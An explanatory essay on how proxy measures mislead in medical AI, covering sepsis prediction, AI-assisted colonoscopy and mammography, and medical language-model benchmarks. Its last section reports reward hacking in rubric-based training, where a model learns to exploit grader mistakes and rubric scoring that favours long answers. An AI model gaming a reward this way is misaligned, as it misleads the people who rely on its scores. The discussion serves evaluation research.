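A sepsis warning is most useful to a doctor who doesn't yet suspect sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore tested how accurate the Epic model was before clinicians began to act. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that somebody already suspected sepsis. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

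| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The sepsis model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, says that the data probably encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". An evaluator who includes scores from after the doctor decided to treat credits the model with what the doctor had already worked out.

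Reliance on doctors' orders explains at most part of the Epic model's fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 even though it didn't use orders, so its fall must come from having less information early in a stay or from the way the test works. The same causes may account for more than half of the Epic model's fall.

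The method may also explain why the result was slightly below chance. Kamran and colleagues assigned each hospital stay the model's highest score up to the cut-off. A patient who never develops sepsis may have several days to reach a high score, while a patient with sepsis may have only a few hours before treatment begins. It is fair to conclude that the model gave doctors almost no early information, but not that they should have reversed its advice.

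### The revised model

Epic released its original sepsis model in 2018 and a revised one, which hospitals can tune on their own records, in 2022. Andrew Wong also led the first large independent test of the revised model, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The revised model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so by this test the model gives doctors information they have not yet acted on.

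False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The results also leave out some of the earliest cases, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

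Epic trained the revised model on a research definition called Sepsis-3, which avoids billing codes but still depends on what clinicians do. As Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection, and an infection counts as suspected only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. A case that nobody recognises or treats is therefore not labelled as sepsis. If the model flags that patient, the alert counts as a false alarm, even though an early warning system should find such patients.

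The timing of the label is also questionable. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians using descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 time of onset. A model can therefore predict the label several hours ahead and still be too late to change treatment.

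Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They scored the same predictions against three definitions to measure how much the choice of definition matters.

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Recorded cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
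| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A hospital could honestly quote any of these figures, which also depend on the mix of patients. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not become significantly less accurate when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, that holds when the cutoff was the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. When the cutoff was the first lactate order, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although a precision-based measure of accuracy improved. The revised model is clearly better than the original, but how much warning it gives depends on which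 action counts as the first sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

### When an alert changes the outcome it predicts

Once a hospital shows the scores to its staff, the model can affect its own measured accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop a complication unless someone intervenes. A model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. In a silent trial, where nobody sees the alerts, all 100 complications occur. In live use, staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 60 of the 80 complications expected among them.

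| | Silent trial | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded complications | 100 | 40 |
| Flagged patients with a recorded complication | 80 of 160 (50%) | 20 of 160 (12.5%) |
| Recorded complications that the model had flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| AUROC, if the only scores are "alert" and "no alert" | 0.86 | 0.68 |

The model and the patients are the same in both columns, and live use of the model prevented complications in 60 people. Yet every measure of accuracy is worse for live use, because each prevented complication appears in the records as a false alarm. If treatment had prevented all 80 complications, the AUROC would have been 0.42, and an evaluator who looked only at the records might have switched off a very useful system.

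Alerts can also make a model look better than it is when the label depends on what staff do. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for a reason other than sepsis, and under Sepsis-3 that patient may then count as a sepsis case. If this happened with 20 of the 80 false alarms in the silent trial, and treatment prevented no cases, the proportion of alerts followed by a recorded case would rise from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

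Prevented cases probably don't explain the original Epic model's poor accuracy. Kamran and colleagues used scores that could have triggered real alerts, but they point out that the 2021 study found much the same accuracy after excluding the stays in which alerts were possible. They also cite a study that found patients with sepsis received antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used the model. If the alerts did not speed up treatment, they can't have prevented many cases.

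Wong and colleagues collected their data on the revised model after the hospitals had begun to use its alerts, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated its measured accuracy. They found that the rate of recorded sepsis stayed close to its earlier level. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since extra diagnoses could have offset prevented cases. The comparison between versions may also favour the new one, because it was sending alerts while the old one ran in the background. Any extra cultures would therefore have gone to patients the new model had flagged.

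Dutta and colleagues avoided both problems by hiding the scores from clinicians. Their AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 is within the range that Wong and colleagues found in live use, so inflation probably doesn't explain much of the revised model's good performance. But Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently, because the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care. Monitoring a deployed model has to allow for the effect of the model's own alerts.

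### Pressure on the sepsis label

The main faults in Epic's original sepsis label existed before any hospital used the model. The label relied on billing codes, which record sepsis imprecisely, and it dated sepsis from the doctor's intervention, so it couldn't be used to test whether the model was ahead of the doctor. The model was then trained to use whatever predicted that label, including antibiotics. This training optimised the model for a poor proxy but didn't change the proxy itself.

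Federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis care, and Kamran and colleagues note that SEP-1, the treatment standard behind the quality reports, encourages staff to treat early. A doctor who wants to meet the standard may order a lactate test or antibiotics sooner, so more treatment comes before patients meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A model that relies on doctors' orders would then seem to give earlier warnings, even though the model had not changed. This would be an instance of Campbell's law, but Kamran and colleagues did not compare hospitals with and without the incentive, so their results don't show how large the effect is.

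Pressure could also distort the evidence that alerts save lives. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of a patient with sepsis dying in hospital were 44 per cent lower after the hospital introduced alerts based on the Epic model. Dutta and colleagues caution that the study relied on billing codes and staff may have recorded milder cases during a campaign to improve sepsis care. If a hospital records 100 cases with 20 deaths, then adds 50 mild cases with no deaths, its sepsis mortality falls from 20 to about 13 per cent although the number of deaths is unchanged.

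## Detection rates in AI-assisted colonoscopy and mammography

Recording more mild cases can make sepsis care look better than it is, and software that helps doctors find more growths in the bowel or breast may also look better than it is. Cancer screening is meant to prevent serious illness and death, but it may take a decade to learn whether it has. Researchers therefore often use a *surrogate outcome*, a result they can measure early in place of the one that matters to the patient.

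A surrogate is useful if treatments that improve it also improve the final outcome. A strong correlation between the two doesn't guarantee this. A high fever often goes with a severe infection, but paracetamol lowers the fever without treating the infection. This kind of causal failure is the main worry about detection rates in colonoscopy.

### A quality measure for doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Most bowel cancers develop from polyps, small growths that the doctor can remove during the examination. The most common precancerous type is the adenoma. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the percentage of their screening colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

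Health services need a measure like this because doctors differ widely and a doctor who misses an adenoma usually never hears about it. Counting later cancers would be more direct, but they are too rare. In *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014) found that, on average, fewer than one in 1,000 patients a year developed bowel cancer after the examination.

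When Corley and colleagues began their study, American professional societies already recommended minimum detection rates of 25 per cent for male patients and 15 per cent for female patients, although there was little evidence that the rate predicted cancer. They used records of 314,872 colonoscopies performed by 136 specialists at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health care organisation, between 1998 and 2010. They divided the specialists into five groups by detection rate and counted *interval cancers*, defined as bowel cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after a colonoscopy.

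| Doctor's detection rate | Interval cancers per 10,000 person-years | Adjusted risk, relative to the lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4–19.1% | 9.8 | 1.00 |
| 19.1–23.9% | 8.6 | 0.93 |
| 23.9–28.4% | 8.0 | 0.85 |
| 28.4–33.5% | 7.0 | 0.70 |
| 33.5–52.5% | 4.8 | 0.52 |

The adjustment accounted for the patient's age, sex, other illnesses and reason for the colonoscopy. Each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of interval cancer. Patients of doctors in the top group had a 62 per cent lower risk of fatal interval cancer than patients of doctors in the bottom group. Few proxy measures in medicine or AI have such good evidence.

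But the study compared different doctors and didn't follow what happened when a doctor's detection rate changed. Corley and colleagues point out that doctors who find fewer adenomas may also remove them less completely, which would account for some of the extra cancers. They ask for studies of whether raising the rate improves outcomes.

Pilonis and colleagues later studied 789 doctors in Poland and their 485,615 screening colonoscopies from 2000 to 2017. Healio's *Improved physician ADR from a baseline of less than 26%* (2025) reports that the link between a doctor's improvement in adenoma detection rate (ADR) and patients' cancer rates depended on the doctor's starting ADR. Among doctors who began below 26 per cent, patients of those who improved had 31.8 cancers per 100,000 person-years, against 40.7 for patients of those who didn't. Among doctors who began at 26 per cent or above, the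 figure was about 23 whether they improved or not, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to improve, so the better results may partly reflect other changes in their work. Still, the study suggests that ADR is most informative at the low end.

### What the software finds

Computer-aided detection software analyses the camera's video during the examination and marks possible polyps on the screen. Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients and found a detection rate of 36.7 per cent without the software and 44.7 per cent with it. In some trials, patients had two examinations in a row to show what the first had missed. The software cut the proportion of missed adenomas from 35.3 to 16.1 per cent, according to the summary in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*.

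The effect on *advanced* adenomas, which are larger or have more abnormal tissue and are more likely to become cancer, was much smaller. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports pooled averages per colonoscopy. The software added 0.22 adenomas to an average of 0.65, but only 0.01 advanced adenomas to an average of 0.12, and the second difference could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas made up about 18 per cent of the adenomas doctors found unaided and about 5 per cent of the extra ones found with the software. This comparison is rough because more trials reported all adenomas than reported advanced ones.

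When the pooled analysis also counted advanced *sessile serrated lesions*, the proportion of patients with at least one advanced growth was 11.5 per cent without the software and 12.7 per cent with it. These lesions are harder to see than most polyps and can also turn into cancer. The software may therefore slightly improve detection of the growths that matter most. But doctors knew whether it was on, so some of the difference may come from doctors looking harder.

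Individual trials show the same pattern. In Taiwan, Hsu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,457 adults to colonoscopy with or without the software. Their report, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found that the average number of very small adenomas per colonoscopy rose from 0.75 to 0.91 with the software, but the number measuring 6 millimetres or more did not change significantly. A Spanish trial found advanced growths in 34.8 per cent of patients with the software and 34.6 per cent without it (Healio, 2023). Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, describe an Italian trial of more than 1,000 people that also found more adenomas but no more patients with advanced ones. The Spanish and Italian trials both enrolled people who had tested positive for blood in their stool. Doctors already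 find many growths in this group, so the software may have had little to add.

The detection rate does not always rise with AI assistance. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial with 497 patients in Europe and Canada, the rate was 38.4 per cent with the software and 37.7 per cent without it.

The best evidence from routine practice comes from American veterans' hospitals, which randomly chose the sites that received the AI devices. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at 42 sites with the devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at 97 sites without them. Even doctors whose rates started above 65 per cent improved. The researchers had no data on polyp size and found no significant difference in the number of cancers detected.

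### Why the old association may not carry over

Corley and colleagues collected their data before this AI software existed. A doctor with a high detection rate in those years had probably cleaned and inspected the bowel wall more thoroughly, and so saw more of it. The software can only mark what the camera already shows. Clinical experts made this point to NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments and technology, and warned that the older evidence might not apply to AI. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) also records their concern that doctors rarely miss large polyps even without the software. One expert said fewer than 0.1 per cent of polyps under 5 millimetres develop into cancer.

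If the old association came partly from better polyp removal, the software won't reproduce that part either, because it doesn't operate the instruments.

The way the rate is calculated makes the problem worse, because it counts patients with at least one adenoma, whatever the size or number. A doctor who finds one tiny adenoma in each of two patients has a rate of 100 per cent, while a doctor who finds three large ones in the first patient and none in the second has a rate of 50 per cent. Puig and Pellisé mention the "one-and-done" problem, in which a doctor gains nothing on this measure by continuing to search after finding one adenoma. Counting adenomas per colonoscopy rewards further searching but still gives a tiny adenoma the same weight as a large one.

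Finding the extra adenomas still has some value. The software reduces the number of missed adenomas, which shows that doctors overlook many that are visible on the screen, and some small adenomas grow. But the trials can't show how much a higher detection rate reduces interval cancers. If each percentage point corresponded to the same 3 per cent reduction as in Corley's data, an 8-point rise would cut interval cancers by about 22 per cent (0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78). If nearly all the extra adenomas are harmless, the reduction could be close to zero.

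### Three guidelines from much the same evidence

In 2025 three expert panels reviewed the trials and reached different conclusions. They relied on shared reviews and on a computer simulation of 100,000 people aged 60 to 69. The table gives the simulation's ten-year estimates per 10,000 patients.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 |
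| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 |

On these figures, about 58 more people need follow-up for each cancer prevented. The estimates for cancers and deaths are very uncertain, and both ranges include the possibility of harm.

The BMJ panel made a weak recommendation against routine use. Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* that the benefits were small and doubtful, while many patients would probably face burdens such as extra colonoscopies. They also gave weight to patients' worries about anxiety and overdiagnosis, meaning the detection of polyps that would never have caused harm.

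The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by 13 votes to 6. Bretthauer and colleagues had the same estimates as the BMJ panel, but the majority thought most well-informed patients who had already agreed to a colonoscopy would accept more follow-up for a chance of avoiding cancer. The panels therefore disagreed mostly about what patients want, and both had to guess because neither had studies that asked patients about this software in particular.

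The American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against AI-assisted colonoscopy. It accepted that the software helps doctors find polyps but thought its effect on cancer was unclear. Its panel found only very low-certainty evidence for several critical long-term outcomes, according to The Hospitalist (2025). The association told doctors not to feel obliged to use the software, but encouraged them to start using it as it improves.

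The simulation converted detection rates into cancers using the association between the two in an observational study of doctors. Its estimate of 11 fewer cancers therefore assumes that a percentage point gained by software prevents as much cancer as one gained by a better doctor, which is the point in dispute. If the software's gains prevent less, the benefit would be smaller, but much of the extra follow-up would remain.

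Supporters reply that it would be odd to ignore the field's best-established quality measure. Jason Dominitz, who led the veterans' study, told GI & Hepatology News that nobody knows for certain whether higher detection will reduce cancer, but there is "good reason to think it might". He added that in other research the software also increased detection of advanced polyps. The veterans' health service has since decided to buy the devices for all its hospitals. In March 2026, NICE allowed English hospitals to use six products for four years, on condition that the companies collect evidence on the size and type of polyps found and on later cancers.

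### Early data on later cancers

GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports on a large American analysis that found nearly half the rate of interval cancer with AI-assisted colonoscopy compared with earlier practice. The analysis compared two periods, 2015–2019 and 2022–2025, with more than 1.5 million matched patients in each, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*. Any other improvement between those periods, such as in equipment or training, would look like an effect of AI.

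The size of the drop is a reason for caution. Halving the risk is roughly the difference between Corley's worst and best groups of doctors, whose typical detection rates were 22 points apart. An 8-point rise from software should not do as much, even if each point lowered the risk as much as it did among those doctors. A large randomised trial under way in Europe should give better evidence on cancers and deaths, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*.

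### Detection without the software

Doctors may also come to depend on the software's marks on the screen. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this by comparing colonoscopies done without the software before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after.

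All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the fall. But the study is a before-and-after comparison over a short period, and the patients or the workload may have changed at the same time as the software. NICE considered a British study with a similar design, along with reports of falling rates from other countries, and judged that such studies can't support strong conclusions about lost skill.

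If the fall is real, it may matter more than a rise of the same size from software. A doctor who inspects the bowel less carefully will miss growths of every kind, and in Corley's data this sort of difference between doctors was associated with more cancer. A hospital could report a higher overall detection rate while its doctors became worse at examinations without the software. This would fit Campbell's second claim, that a target can distort the process it monitors, although the Polish doctors may not have been chasing a target.

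### The same question in mammography

In mammography, which is X-ray screening for breast cancer, the software helps radiologists find cancer itself, so nobody has to guess how many precancerous growths would have progressed. But a higher cancer detection rate is still a surrogate. Some of the extra cancers would have caused symptoms within a year or two, and finding them sooner may save lives. Others grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else without noticing them. Finding one of these is *overdiagnosis*, and it leads to surgery and other treatment with no benefit. Doctors can't tell the two kinds apart in an individual patient, because they treat nearly every cancer they find.

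In mammography, interval cancers are those diagnosed between one screening and the next. Their number should fall if software finds dangerous cancers earlier and stay the same if it finds only harmless ones, so counting them helps to distinguish the two cases.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. This cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. Hernström and colleagues published the detection results in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues published the final results, with two years of follow-up, in *The Lancet* in 2026.

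| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Invasive cancers among these | 270 | 217 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher with AI, and it succeeded. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a plausible range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This is good evidence that hospitals can halve much of the reading work without missing many more cancers, but not proof that the software prevents interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of an aggressive type (43 against 59), which is encouraging, but differences this small could be due to chance.

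Sensitivity, the share of all recorded cancers that screening caught, is weaker evidence than it looks because overdiagnosed cancers count as successes and so raise it. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the AI group had still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4 per cent. Most of the apparent improvement would then have occurred without any benefit to patients.

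Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. The other 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have found at a later round, or ones that would never have caused harm. Later rounds can help distinguish these possibilities, since early detection should leave fewer cancers to find next time. Of the 76, 23 were *in situ*, meaning that they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and some *in situ* cancers never do.

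MASAI can't yet show whether the software reduces deaths. Two years is too short, because women may die of breast cancer many years after diagnosis. Deaths are also much rarer than interval cancers, so even a trial of this size might miss a real difference. Any difference in deaths will be harder to detect if women in both groups later have AI-supported screening. The trial used one program in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists, so hospitals with a different program or less experienced staff might not get the same results.

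## Examination scores and rubric benchmarks for medical language models

Screening trials may take a decade to show whether software prevents deaths, but developers want to know within days whether a new medical language model is any good. They usually rely instead on its score on questions from doctors' licensing exams. Since 2025, developers have also used rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain, first to score models and then to train them.

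### How licensing questions became the standard score

MedQA, released in 2021, is a collection of multiple-choice questions. Most come from medical licensing exams, and they are available in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, according to *Relation-aware dynamic knowledge subgraph enhanced large language models*. Jin, a medical AI researcher, calls it perhaps the most commonly used test of its kind in medicine and notes that it can be marked without a clinician. BLEU spread through machine translation for much the same reason.

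Companies also use exam results as publicity. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski recalls OpenEvidence announcing that its AI was the first to score 100 per cent on the US licensing exam. He asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the tool had done badly.

A human candidate's licensing exam score predicts more than the exam itself measures. Someone who passes has normally spent years seeing patients under supervision, and has learned to notice that a person looks ill or to ask again when an answer doesn't fit. The exam tests little of this, but people who know the material have usually learned these skills too. A language model can get the same score after training on text alone, so its score may accurately measure what the exam covers and still be a poor guide to how it would deal with patients.

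Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, treat this as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. The weakness would exist even if nobody had tuned a model for the exam. Tuning can make it worse, because training on exam-style questions raises the score without supplying any of the missing experience.

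### Changing the questions

Changing exam questions slightly can show what the score measures. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of them. The researchers reasoned that a model that works through the case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same.

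| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

Each model's score probably dropped partly because the new questions are harder. The original version only requires recognising the best option, while the new one requires being sure that every other option is wrong. Doctors might score lower on the new version too, but none took the test. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had identical scores on the original questions, ended up 25 points apart on the new ones. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason step by step, had the smallest drops.

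*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested six models on questions that pair a short case with a medical image. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9 to 67.6 per cent on a set of questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on a set from the medical journal *JAMA*. A high score on the *JAMA* set is therefore weak evidence that a model can read images.

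Clinicians then picked 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 20 per cent. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

| Change to the options | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Put in a different order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 20.0% | 90.9% |

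When the options were reordered, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly without the image and eight more with it. Gu and colleagues write in their abstract that models "flip answers under trivial prompt changes", but for reordering, this fits the results without the image much better than those with it. The last row is more informative because GPT-5, without the image, dropped to guessing once the original wrong options were gone. Its above-chance score must therefore have come from the familiar set of options rather than from the case.

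GPT-4o scored 3.4 per cent without the images because it often refused to answer. A patient would want a doctor to refuse too if the scan were missing, but the benchmark counts refusals as failures. A developer training for a higher score would therefore have a reason to remove this behaviour.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent, which they interpret as reliance on learned links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 evidently responded to the new image about half the time.

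These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drops may not apply to models released in late 2026. Newer work still reports a gap between exams and other medical tasks. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) gives this gap as the reason for building a benchmark whose questions can be regenerated. BRIDGE, a benchmark from Mass General Brigham, uses health records, case reports and consultations. Top models can score about 92 on medical exams but only 44.8 on BRIDGE, according to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026). The two scores aren't directly comparable, since BRIDGE may set harder tasks or mark them more strictly. It would be more useful to know whether the models with the best exam scores also do best on BRIDGE.

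### Members of the public with a chatbot

In an exam, somebody has already selected the relevant facts and written them down clearly. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which ordinary people had to select and describe the facts themselves. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and 1,298 participants in the UK had to say what might be wrong and what to do next. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

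Given the full scenarios, the models identified the conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group.

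People often left out facts the models needed, and the models often mixed good and bad advice. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports that two participants described the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who wrote "terrible" headache was told to lie down in a dark room.

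The models in the trial lost most of their skill at naming conditions when they were in conversation. Separately, their advice on what to do was mediocre even when they had all the facts. A benchmark limited to diagnosis would have tested only what they did best.

Developers often test chatbots with simulated users, in which a second language model plays the patient. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but in the Oxford trial, simulated conversations did not predict the difficulties real participants had. Research outside medicine suggests why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, complained less when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the AI more favourably. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated messages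 were also wordier and easier to read, with fewer grammatical errors. Choosing the chatbot that does best with such users therefore favours one that works well with unusually helpful patients.

The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and newer models might ask better questions. Designers can also try to make the conversation easier. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* describes how developers in Beijing consulted 20 patients and carers and 16 community health workers, who reported trouble starting a conversation and correcting the chatbot's mistakes. The developers then designed the dialogue to address these problems.

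*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three 2026 chatbots on 150 respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically acceptable answers to 88.0 per cent of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.3 per cent and Grok 4.1 to 74.0 per cent. All three did worse on questions with higher medical risk.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied the circumstances to obtain 960 responses. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies. In borderline cases, it was also more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care, when friends or family played down the symptoms.

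Advisory Board (2026) reports that OpenAI said the test did not reflect normal use, because the tool is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context. Kucharski quotes researchers who also found that a headline rate of this kind depended heavily on the test's format. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to good results from written cases. In the Oxford trial, conversation with real people made the results worse.

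### HealthBench and its rubrics

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 as an alternative to multiple choice. It contains 5,000 medical conversations, and physicians wrote a rubric for each one. A language model acts as the grader and decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Criteria carry points, which are negative for things that an answer should avoid. A common way to combine them is

score = (points for all criteria that the answer meets) / (total positive points available)

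with results below 0 counted as 0.

Suppose a parent asks about a fever in a six-week-old baby, which needs urgent medical attention. A hypothetical rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to get the baby seen immediately, 3 for listing danger signs, and 2 each for advice on measuring temperature, feeding and medicines. A short answer with the urgent instruction and the danger signs scores 8/14, or 0.57. A long answer that covers everything except the urgent instruction scores 9/14, or 0.64. Because the rubric adds up the points, the three pieces of advice together outweigh the urgent instruction, even though that instruction matters most.

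Model graders agree with human experts fairly well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders in medicine and science. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range earlier work reported for agreement between human graders.

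Later evaluations have changed in response to known problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that some evaluations now penalise long answers on HealthBench, and cites a successor, HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' real chats.

### What happens when rubrics become rewards

Within months of HealthBench's release, researchers were using rubrics to train models. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical question, guided by a reference answer. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, graded each new answer against the criteria, and the training algorithm used the grade as the reward. The best version scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's overall rating without a rubric.

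In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of HealthBench's own questions and kept 1,000 for testing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Testing on held-out questions shows whether a model has learned more than the answers to particular questions, but not whether it has merely learned to satisfy this kind of rubric. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini both as the judge in training and as the grader in the final test, so any grading mistakes the model had learned to exploit could also raise its final score.

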